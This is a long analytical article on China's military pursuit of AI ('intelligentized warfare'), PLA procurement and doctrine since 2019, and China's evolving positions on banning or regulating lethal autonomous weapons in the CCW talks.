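# Chinese military AI, intelligentized warfare and autonomous weapons diplomacy since 2019

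## The Chinese military's turn to AI, up to the July 2019 white paper

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has worked for roughly the past decade to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into its weapons, command systems and training. PLA writers call this process "intelligentization" (智能化) and expect it to lead to "intelligentized warfare", or war with AI at its center. Over the same period, China's diplomats have argued in international talks that people must keep control of weapons, and they have supported a ban on a narrowly defined class of autonomous weapons. In July 2019, the Chinese government presented its military thinking on AI to foreign readers in a defense white paper (an official statement of policy), which described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". That thinking was already several years old, and it followed the pattern of an earlier change in the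 PLA based on information technology.

### Forms of war

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. The Party founded it in 1927, more than two decades before the People's Republic existed, and still directs it through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The government's *White Paper on China's National Defense in 2002* (2002) calls it "a people's army created and led by the Communist Party". By 2019 the PLA had about two million active personnel, after a cut of 300,000 under Xi.

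PLA theorists hold that war passes through successive "forms" (战争形态). *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm 2020) describes a form of war as an assessment of the objective conditions that drive how armies fight, now and in the future. Mechanized war depends on machines with engines, such as tanks, aircraft and warships. In informatized war (official translators write "informationized"), sensors, networks and shared data connect those machines, and an army that loses its network can lose the use of its machines. In intelligentized war, AI would take over part of the work of sensing, deciding and acting.

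An army built for one form of war is poorly suited to the next, so if the leadership judges that the form of war is changing, it has grounds to change what the PLA buys, how it organizes its units and what it teaches its officers. *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare* (Yatsuzuka, 2019), from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, traces the strategies that followed from such judgments. Mao Zedong planned to draw a stronger invader deep into Chinese territory and wear it down. Under Deng Xiaoping, the emphasis moved to defending the homeland beyond its borders. Under Jiang Zemin, the PLA studied the American performance in the Gulf War and prepared for "local wars under high-tech conditions". Under Hu Jintao, it prepared for local wars under conditions of informatization.

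The shift to informatization is the closest precedent for 2019. In *White Paper on China's National Defense in 2002*, the government wrote that "the form of war is becoming increasingly information-oriented", but its declared strategy did not yet reflect this and was still to win local wars under "modern, especially high-tech conditions". Chinese military writers then argued vigorously over what information technology had changed, and Dahm credits that argument with producing the PLA's later doctrine, which centers on control of information. According to China Brief's *China's Emerging National Defense Strategy*, published in 2004, the PLA stopped seeking superiority through mechanization alone and began to pursue mechanization and informatization together.

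That article dates the new strategy to 2002. *China's New Military Strategy* (Fravel, 2015) dates it to 2004, when the government confirmed it in that December's white paper. The wording had changed little by a further revision in 2014, when the PLA went from preparing for local wars "under informatized conditions" to preparing for "informatized local wars".

### From the first essays to the white paper

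PLA writers soon began to write about the next form of warfare. In January 2016 Pang Hongliang wrote in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, that an intelligentized military revolution was dawning. In March Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and within weeks the journal *China Military Science* printed a summary of a workshop on the match and the intelligentization of military command. Yatsuzuka finds the phrase "intelligent warfare" in Chinese papers and newspapers from about 2017, so the term "intelligentization" seems to have caught on slightly earlier.

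These writers paid close attention to other armies. In late 2014, the US Department of Defense launched its Third Offset Strategy to preserve the American military lead through new technology. Kania (2019), in The Diplomat, describes Chinese strategists' intense interest in it. Yatsuzuka cites a *PLA Daily* commentary that presented a 2013 American robotics roadmap and a 2014 Russian military robotics plan as signs that the race had already started.

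The leadership took up the idea in 2017. In July the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan calling for AI to move between civilian and military use, with command, simulation and equipment among the military applications. On 18 October Xi told the 19th Party Congress, the Party's five-yearly gathering, that the armed forces would "speed up development of intelligent military". He listed this alongside new combat forces, realistic training and joint operations. Xi set no date for intelligentization, though he did for other military goals: basic mechanization by 2020, basic modernization by 2035 and "world-class forces" by mid-century.

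Even so, Yatsuzuka observes that Chinese debate over an intelligent military suddenly became active after the speech. Days later Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, called intelligentization a strategic opportunity for "overtaking on the curve" (弯道超车). The image comes from motor racing, where a driver who trails on the straight can pass a rival by taking the bend more tightly. Dahm describes the PLA as hoping to overtake the United States and Russia this way whenever technology changes direction. The idea would have appealed to an army that was behind in both of the earlier forms.

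The white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), came out on 24 July 2019, the first in four years. The state news agency's announcement, Xinhua's *China issues white paper on national defense in new era* (2019), gave the paper's purpose as helping the international community understand China's defense. The white paper mentions AI in a passage on military competition, alongside quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things. It says that war "is evolving in form towards informationized warfare", and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The equivalent sentence in the 2015 white paper mentioned only informatization.

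The official English translation obscures a term of art. In Chinese, the names of the three stages share the suffix 化 (*hua*), which works like "-ization": 机械化 is mechanization, 信息化 is informatization and 智能化 is intelligentization. The translators kept the suffix for the first two but used "intelligent" for the third (in 2015 they had used "smart"). A commitment to speed up "military intelligentization" thus became one to "speed up the development of intelligent military". Kania prefers the literal "intelligentization" because it shows how the three stages relate to each other.

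The Chinese text also puts the new form of war a little nearer than the official English does. 初现端倪 means that the first signs have appeared, which is stronger than "on the horizon". Dahm goes further and argues that the first half of the sentence describes an evolution *within* informatized warfare, whereas in the official English war is moving towards it. This is harder to accept, because the Chinese preposition 向 means "towards", and Kania translates the clause that way too. On the plainer reading, the government thought that war was still moving towards informatized warfare when the first signs of intelligentized warfare appeared.

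The white paper states bluntly that the PLA has not finished mechanizing and urgently needs better "informationization". It says the PLA faces "technology surprise", meaning a rival's sudden technical advance, and a growing generational gap in technology, and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". The new equipment it names is a tank, a destroyer, a fighter aircraft and a ballistic missile. Kania concludes that the PLA has to carry out all three transformations at the same time because some of its units are much further along than others.

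The admission of weakness fits the longer record, although governments can also use warnings about falling behind to justify their budgets. Seventeen years after the 2002 white paper, the PLA's leaders still considered informatization urgent and unfinished. Given that precedent, the 2019 sentence is best read as a forecast about war in general, not a claim about what the PLA could already do.

### How much weight a Chinese text carries

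Foreign analysts of the PLA work mostly from published Chinese texts, which vary widely in authority. *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'* (Wuthnow and Fravel, 2022) ranks highest those that officially represent the PLA or the Party, which include white papers, statements by defense spokespersons and Party documents such as Xi's report to the Party Congress. These texts show what the leadership has agreed to state in public, not everything it intends. They are also among the least detailed sources. *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* (Kania, 2019) describes the 2019 white paper as a tool of signaling and propaganda that reveals little of substance.

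Wuthnow and Fravel rank below them "semi-authoritative" works, which are written by PLA institutions or by individuals in a position to know. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for senior officers that has appeared in competing editions from the PLA's National Defense University and its Academy of Military Sciences. Wuthnow's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021) classes the book as teaching material and does not call it doctrine. But some of the textbook's judgments are probably based on classified documents, which makes it useful evidence of what the PLA tells its commanders.

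Essays in newspapers and journals rank lower still, although most of the vivid claims about AI appear in them. Dahm sensibly cautions that the military establishment tacitly endorses what the *PLA Daily* prints, but that officers also use the paper to argue with one another, often as contrarians. A foreign reader can easily mistake one side of an argument for an order. A single essay proposing a robot swarm is evidence only of one officer's view. The evidence of official thinking is much stronger if many authors converge on a point over several years and the textbooks then adopt it.

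The PLA's strategy is set out in a "military strategic guideline" (军事战略方针), which Fravel describes as authoritative guidance from the Central Military Commission for all of the PLA's combat-related activities. Its text would settle most questions, but China has never openly published the content of a guideline when it changed one. In the 2019 white paper, the government named a "military strategic guideline for a new era" and repeated some general principles, such as active defense and striking only after an attack, but did not disclose the rest.

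Outsiders have therefore had to infer whether the new guideline was about AI. Yatsuzuka, writing within weeks of the white paper, thought it seemed to be about intelligent warfare. Wuthnow and Fravel, who had more evidence, checked whether the official vocabulary for each of a guideline's six components had changed after January 2019. Apart from the name, they found no change that would point to a major shift, and they concluded that the guideline was largely a relabeling of the 2014 one. Their view is better supported, though it too rests on published wording. If they are right, the PLA's governing strategy in 2019 was still about winning informatized local wars, and intelligentization was a direction of development that had not yet displaced it.

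### Autonomy, human control and the law

Much of the vocabulary of autonomous weapons diplomacy concerns the division of work between people and machines. A gun guarding a fence, for example, is *remote-controlled* if a soldier in a bunker watches through its camera and makes every decision to aim and fire. It is *automatic* if it follows one fixed rule, such as firing whenever something breaks a beam of light along the fence, whether that is an intruder or a deer. It is *autonomous* if its software examines the camera image, judges whether a moving shape is an armed person, and selects and fires at a target without further human action. The line between automatic and autonomous is blurred because all software follows rules of some kind, but autonomous weapons infer more from their surroundings, which makes it harder for their operators to predict what they will shoot at.

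People can stay involved with the autonomous gun in two main ways. With a human "in the loop", the software finds a target, but the gun fires only if a soldier approves that particular attack. With a human "on the loop", the gun fires on its own while a soldier watches and can stop it. If the radio link fails or the soldier looks away, the first gun won't fire, but the second will keep firing. Even approval may mean little if the soldier has two seconds to decide and nothing to go on except the software's assessment. Governments that call for "human control" mean that people should keep enough judgment over the use of force and enough power to halt it, but they disagree about how much is enough.

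International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, obliges those who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions to spare civilians. These duties fall on people. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, broadly, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and the worry is that nobody may be able to fulfill these duties at the moment of attack. States have not agreed on a definition of LAWS, and China argues for a narrow one.

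They have discussed the matter mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including blinding lasers and some uses of landmines. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which despite its name consists of government delegations, has met under the treaty to consider LAWS. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol even if a large majority supports it.

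## What intelligentized warfare means to the PLA, and how much of it has been built, 2019 to 2026

PLA writers agree more on what AI should do in a war than on how to define intelligentized warfare. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the US research organization CNA, coded by theme 52 articles published between Xi's Party Congress speech in October 2017 and December 2020. More than two-thirds came from the *PLA Daily*, and researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote over a quarter. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that such newspaper essays often skip technical problems. Many of the PLA writers share expectations about speed, drones and attacks on the enemy's judgment.

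### Speed, swarms and attacks on judgment

PLA writers borrow the "OODA loop" from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one sees), deciding and acting. A commander who completes the cycle faster leaves the enemy responding to a situation that has already changed. In informatized warfare, networks pass information faster, but people still have to interpret it. PLA writers expect AI to speed up the whole cycle, and some think decision times could shrink from seconds to milliseconds. A few conclude from this that AI will favor whoever strikes first.

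They also expect uncrewed systems to become the main fighting force, usually in teams with people. Human–machine teaming comes up in 34 of the 52 articles. The operation they discuss most is the swarm, in which many cheap drones coordinate among themselves. One author imagines thousands of them exhausting an expensive air-defense system. Others describe "Trojan horse" drones that hide near a target and wait for an order. Some writers, however, argue that better AI will let smaller units achieve what large ones did before.

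An enemy that relies on AI is also open to new kinds of attack. PLA writers propose corrupting its data, tampering with its command software and taking over its machines. One gives the example of a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, where Russian troops used electronic warfare to seize control of 6 of the 13 drones. PLA writers group such methods with propaganda under "cognitive warfare", which targets the enemy's perceptions and decisions. Some of this writing is fanciful. One author cites unnamed media reports that US forces used a "brain-control weapon" on Iraqi insurgents in 2007.

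The less exotic ideas fit established PLA thinking. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, connect them to "system destruction warfare", the theory that an army wins by paralyzing the sensors, networks and command posts that hold the enemy's forces together. A newer concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", adds AI to help find the weak points.

### One strike, step by step

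A hypothetical attack on an enemy destroyer shows how the parts would work together. The sequence combines the roles that PLA writers give to people and machines with the kinds of software the PLA has asked companies to supply. It does not describe a known Chinese system.

A commander decides to open hostilities and orders a force to disable the destroyer. Satellites, drones and sonar then collect more images and signals than any staff could review, and software picks out the objects that might be warships. Other software merges the reports, so that a radar return and a photograph of the same ship count as one ship, and predicts where the ship will be in an hour. A planning program offers the commander several plans with different weapons and timings. The commander approves one, and a swarm takes off. The drones divide the work among themselves. Some jam the ship's radar while others attack,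 and if the ship shoots a few down, the rest take over their tasks. Afterwards, software uses drone images to estimate the damage, and the commander decides whether to strike again or break off.

In this version, a person approves the attack on a particular ship. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also found a looser arrangement, in which people choose the targets, assign the mission and define success. The weapons then scout, strike and assess the damage on their own, so the commander's last decision might come well before any drone has found the ship. Critics argue that China's definition of LAWS is narrow enough to permit such weapons.

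Most of the PLA writers want people to keep command at the strategic level but disagree about the levels below it. One would keep human control throughout the OODA loop. Another warns that total autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race". A minority expect future combat to become too fast and complicated for people to stay in the loop, and one of these writers cites AlphaGo's victory at Go as evidence.

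### The 2020 textbook and the missing definition

The National Defense University's 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* brought these ideas into the education of senior officers. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) finds that the textbook raised intelligentized warfare to the dominant model of future conflict, with AI, autonomy, big data and cognitive operations as essential elements. Mayer also finds that it presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not as a reason to give subordinates more freedom.

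Mayer's description of this as a codification of doctrine seems too strong for teaching material. The textbook also retains older ideas. Probasco and colleagues cite it for the view that success in any domain depends on dominating information, which is the core idea of informatized warfare.

The textbook did not settle what the term means either. A year later, Pollpeter and Kerrigan still saw no consensus on a definition, and most of the articles they reviewed did not offer one. One of the few that did described AI that would "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence", which is broad enough to cover almost anything. Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought the PLA would have to agree on the basics before it could write a doctrine, but expected it to adopt AI in the meantime. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reported that the PLA had still not released official guidance on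 its concepts for intelligentized warfare. He considered the vagueness deliberate.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

Procurement records are a check on the essays, because a military probably wants what it pays for. The main studies come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning* drew on 343 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA and state-owned defense companies awarded between April and November 2020. CSET later released the notices as *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*. The report found PLA units and laboratories working on autonomous undersea vehicles and on systems to jam American sensors. CSET also thought the PLA might put AI on board its vehicles and weapons so they could keep operating if their networks failed. Command systems and automated targeting software were the least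 common purchases.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, using keyword searches and a language model to find the AI-related ones. They counted 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract. The organizations with the most contracts were state-owned arms companies. But of the 338 organizations with two or more contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Together, these companies won 764 contracts. The awards indicate that some civilian technology companies work for the military, as China's leaders have long wanted.

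The 2,090 notices that gave a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, which is small compared with estimates of China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The "AI-related" label is broad and includes virtual reality, data collection and factory robots. From May to December, the months covered in both years, the number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16 percent increase, but their counts show an increase of about 20 percent. The data exclude secret contracts, so it is unknown how well the public ones represent the whole.

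For the 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues turned to the stage before a contract. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years, translated them with a language model and read a large subset by hand. Many of the requests match the doctrine closely:

- Decision-support software that would follow world events, predict unrest and help commanders plan, including one system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles.
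- Software to recognize and track ships, vehicles and satellites, and to improve the homing of torpedoes.
- Undersea sensing, which would help against American submarines.
- A deepfake system with a library of fake video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, along with tools to detect deepfakes.

Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often only three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was mostly building prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems and left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later work. They do not cite individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their interpretations.

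The studies cannot establish that the PLA's use of AI shifted from back-office work to command between 2020 and 2024, because Probasco and colleagues deliberately selected requests about command, intelligence and targeting, and did not count how many fell into each category.

### From tenders to fielded weapons

A procurement request shows that some part of the PLA wanted a system, and a contract award shows that it agreed to pay for one, but neither shows that the system worked or reached a combat unit. News coverage often overlooks this difference. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, covers findings on Chinese AI that two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026. But the procurement records it describes show only that the military sought servers able to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and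 Qwen for a command system.

On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater vehicles and four-legged robots through Beijing. The parade showed that the hardware exists in some form, perhaps only as prototypes, but not how the software selects a target, whether it copes with jamming, or whether a person has to approve an attack.

The PLA has many drones. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, dates the PLA's heavy investment in AI-enabled drones and swarming to before the war in Ukraine. A 2025 scenario from T2COM, a US Army command, describes how existing drones might be used around Taiwan. The WZ-7, BZK-005 and TB-001 would search for ships and missile batteries, and CH-901 one-way attack drones launched from trucks would hit air-defense radars. Much of this American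 scenario would work with human operators at every step.

PLA-linked researchers are at least studying more autonomous weapons. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarizes an article in The Diplomat on their research into lethal drone swarms for urban combat that would strike with minimal human oversight. The Pentagon's latest assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), judges that China "continues to accelerate its development" of military AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) adds that the Pentagon sees Beijing catching up in generative AI. Both judgments concern development, and none of this evidence establishes that the PLA has fielded a swarm that selects and attacks targets without human approval.

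### Overtaking the United States

Chinese strategists hope that AI will let the PLA overtake the United States "on the curve", as Liu Guozhi put it in 2017. The PLA has since made progress on earlier forms of war. In November 2020, the Defense Ministry announced that the PLA had "basically achieved" mechanization, which the white paper had described as unfinished 16 months earlier. But experts who write about AI for a Chinese professional audience are much less confident that it will let the PLA overtake the United States.

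Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of these and defense-industry researchers another 16. They generally hoped the PLA would catch up with or pass the US military, and many worried that it was still behind. Several of the problems they raised, such as keeping networks secure and communications working in a major war, are common to most armed forces.

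Other problems may be worse for the PLA. The authors doubted that it could collect and manage enough good military data, which is hard for a force that has not fought a major war since 1979. They wanted better high-end sensors, stronger technical standards, and more rigorous testing and evaluation. Many did not trust current AI in combat at all, because they feared it could hit civilians or friendly troops, or start or escalate a war by mistake.

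Bresnick's method involves some guesswork. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick took an author's recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the PLA lacked it. This is reasonable, but a recommendation can also be an ordinary request for funding. Not all of the authors would have known about secret programs, and almost all of the articles predate ChatGPT. But censorship would tend to hide doubts, so it is significant that so many were published.

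Chinese developers also still depend on technology from the United States, the country they hope to overtake. Probasco and colleagues found requests for advanced chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. In July 2026, Reuters reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic in defense work. Using American technology can narrow a gap quickly, but it gives the PLA little that the US military could not also have.

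### Commanders, machines and the Party

Bresnick set aside operational concepts and personnel, which may matter as much as the technology. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it does not trust its officers to make good decisions. But Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed AI as a remedy for the "five incapables", the PLA's own phrase for officers who cannot, among other things, judge a situation or make an operational decision. Both can be true, since military newspapers have little reason to tell officers that software should make up for their failings.

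The Party's desire for control could encourage the PLA to adopt some kinds of AI and discourage it from adopting others. AI that gives senior leaders a detailed view of every unit suits a centralized army, and Mayer suggests that it may become a tool for tightening Party control. A weapon that chooses its own targets takes decisions away from both officers and the Party. It is also hard to reconcile with the Maoist teaching, cited by several PLA writers, that people are the decisive factor in war. For these reasons, the PLA will probably adopt AI that advises and monitors sooner than AI that acts alone. But jamming gives it a reason to want autonomous weapons, because a drone that loses its link to headquarters is useless unless it can act by itself, and the PLA considers its own networks vulnerable.

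On 30 July 2026 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to expand the military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He also called for the Party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces. The published account mentions no specific weapon and no date for the intelligent system. In 2017 he had told the PLA to speed up the development of military intelligentization. His emphasis on application in 2026 suggests that he thinks some of the technology is ready to use, though "gradually" implies that the larger system is some way off.

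Senior military academics took up the subject the following month in *China Military Science*, one of China's leading defense journals. The Ukrainian-language *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026) describes two of the articles. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Scholars from the same university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed that people and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans. So the old disagreement about the commander's role continues. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the *PLA Daily* can keep its long-standing promise that commanders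 will stay in charge.

PLA Daily has published both enthusiasm and caution about military AI. In November 2026, its article *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) described AI as entering military affairs at great speed and changing every stage of combat. A month earlier, PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (2026), whose title means "military rules come before algorithms", said that the first signs of intelligentized warfare had appeared (初现端倪), using the same four characters as the government's 2019 white paper. The article warned that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat capability, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone.

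## China's position in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2016 to 2026

China took a position on autonomous weapons before its leaders adopted intelligentization as a goal. China's *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) dates from December 2016, seven months before the State Council's AI plan, and is harsher about these weapons than its papers of 2021, 2022 and 2025. The delegation doubted that lethal autonomous weapons systems could tell soldiers from civilians and called them "incapable of proportionate decisions". It expected them to lower the cost of war and so make wars more frequent. It also did not think states could solve the problem by reviewing the legality of their own new weapons, because such reviews vary between countries and are not binding.

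As a remedy, the delegation proposed a binding protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS", similar to the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The 1995 laser protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it does not forbid them to develop or build such lasers. A protocol on LAWS that closely followed this model would likewise let states develop and build the weapons.

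China also set a precondition, which it has kept ever since, that states first agree on what LAWS are. Many campaigners and some governments wanted to preserve "meaningful human control" over weapons. China rejected the phrase as too vague and asked for a strict definition of the human role, but did not supply one.

### Five characteristics and a ban on use

Delegates from 84 countries attended the GGE's second meeting in April 2018, according to Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. This time China offered a definition. As *China's position on autonomous weapons* sets out, it gave LAWS five essential features:

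- Lethality: the weapon carries a large enough payload to kill.
- Autonomy: no person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effects: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, the setting or the target.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings by itself and gains abilities that people did not expect.

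This definition excludes most of what people usually call autonomous weapons. For example, an autonomous gun guarding a fence would not count as LAWS if a soldier could switch it off.

On 13 April, a few days after China released the paper, its delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that the delegation had stressed the ban was "limited to use only". On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, as Kania notes in CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

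The two announcements are consistent, because a ban on use alone would let a state develop, test and stockpile the weapons. The state would then have them ready if an enemy broke the rules or if it decided to break them itself. Such a ban still has some merit, because inspectors would struggle to police development. The code in an autonomous weapon may look much like the code in a lawful targeting aid, whereas an attack at least leaves evidence.

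The written paper was more guarded than the announcement. In Lawfare, Kania compared it with the 2016 paper and found that China had left out its support for a binding protocol and called only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". Kania read this as strategic ambiguity and an apparent preference for keeping options open. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, by contrast, describes China as still endorsing a binding instrument in 2018. Both accounts can be right, because the delegation asked for a ban during the talks but not in its written paper.

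### Human control without a definition

By December 2021 China was itself using the language of human control. It submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, a meeting held about every five years to review the treaty. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". It does not specify which systems are relevant or how much control is enough, although five years earlier China had objected that "meaningful human control" was vague.

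The wording on stopping a weapon is weaker. States must make "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend it at any time, so a state that tried and failed would have complied. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also called on countries, "especially major countries", to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". This wording does not rule out seeking a lesser advantage, and the ministry expected countries to keep developing advanced weapons for legitimate defense. It wanted people to remain ultimately responsible for what weapons do and warned against using technology before it is mature, but it did not propose a ban on any weapon. The paper makes recommendations to all countries and does not legally bind China.

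### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China returned to the idea of a ban in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the GGE that August. The paper lists nearly the same five characteristics that China had used in 2018 to define LAWS as a whole, when a weapon that lacked any one of them fell outside the subject. In 2022 they defined only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China said states should prohibit. China also added a class of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should regulate.

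China says an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the humanitarian-law principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. This is a marked change from 2016, when China wrote that LAWS could not make proportionate decisions.

China proposed a legal instrument against systems "with all of the five characteristics", again citing the protocol on blinding lasers. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from the US Military Academy at West Point, likewise reads the five as cumulative, meaning that a weapon that lacks even one of them escapes the ban. Four hypothetical weapons show how the test works:

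| Weapon | Lethal | No human control during the task | Nobody can stop it | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No | Acceptable, if it complies with humanitarian law |
| Missile that takes no orders after launch but attacks only warships | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Neither |
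| Drone that nobody can stop and that attacks anyone, running fixed software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| The same drone, running software that keeps learning unpredictably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unacceptable |

China's condition is that people can suspend the weapon "at any time". The munition meets this condition even if nobody approves any of its targets, as long as its operator has a working way to call it back. An enemy could prevent that by jamming the radio link. A strict reading would therefore require the munition to stop attacking whenever it loses contact, which would make it much less useful in the kind of war the PLA expects.

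The missile is not unacceptable under China's criteria, because it distinguishes between targets, but it does not qualify as acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China told states to "prohibit the unacceptable parts and regulate the acceptable parts", but did not say what to do with a weapon that is neither. The Lieber Institute treats everything outside the ban as open to regulation, provided there is "appropriate" human involvement. That is a sensible way to fill the gap, and perhaps what China intended, but China's conditions for an acceptable weapon are stricter. One could also argue that a weapon that fails those conditions should not be used at all. China's proposal would then be much more restrictive than its critics suppose, and would rule out some missiles that cannot be called back after launch.

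This may matter little in practice, because even the rules for acceptable weapons would be national. China wanted countries to choose measures "based on their own national situation" and to share case studies and good practice.

### Would the ban forbid anything new?

Kania called the 2018 definition very narrow, and the 2022 test for a ban is just as narrow. A drone with fixed software that kills anyone it meets, and that nobody can stop, would not be banned because it does not learn. Evolution is also a strange criterion, because a weapon meets it only by developing in ways people did not expect, which its designers can hardly confirm before they deploy it.

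An armed force would be unlikely to want a weapon with all five characteristics, since it could turn on its own side. Using one would also already be illegal, because it would have to kill regardless of its target, and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which China cited in 2016, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The ban might still add something if it covered possession or development, or if an explicit rule made violations harder to excuse. But the protocol that China offers as a model covers only use and transfer.

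That protocol is itself narrow, which gives China a partial defense. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not the many military lasers, such as rangefinders, that might blind someone by accident. States could agree to it partly because it required so little of them. The difference is that armies had been developing blinding lasers, and some had to give them up.

China also argued that a broad ban could damage countries' legitimate defenses and their peaceful use of the same technology. It reasoned that a machine can work autonomously at some steps of the "killing chain", which runs from observing a target to acting against it, without attacking indiscriminately. This argument has considerable merit, because a warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile and could be sunk if a sailor had to approve each shot.

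But this argument against banning all autonomous weapons does not explain why a weapon should need all five characteristics before it is banned. A ban on lethal weapons that either attack indiscriminately or keep learning unpredictably would also allow the ship's defenses. The other governments in Geneva generally don't want to ban all autonomous weapons either. Switzerland told the GGE in September 2026 that it wanted to prohibit certain systems and regulate others, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). China's position has the same two-part structure, so the disagreement is about which systems belong in each category.

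China could also answer that its list was never final. It wrote that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five, encouraged states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, and kept the definition of LAWS open for discussion. More precise criteria would help, but if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, adding characteristics would exclude more weapons from the definition.

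### Support for a treaty, eventually

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, including China's. China has consistently preferred the CCW, where it has a veto. The Assembly votes by majority and could start negotiations over China's objections.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) gives the clearest recent version of the policy. The delegation told the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, in October 2025 that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and that states should first seek consensus on how to characterize LAWS and on the scope of the rules. China also wanted to settle the definition first in 2016, but it did not then make its support for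 a protocol depend on "conditions". The new wording is more cautious, and it allows China to support a treaty indefinitely without agreeing that it is time to negotiate one.

Other governments thought it was time to negotiate. Since 2024 the GGE had been working on a "rolling text", a draft of possible elements for an agreement, which the group's Dutch chair revised after each round of talks. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. A year later, more than 70 supported doing so.

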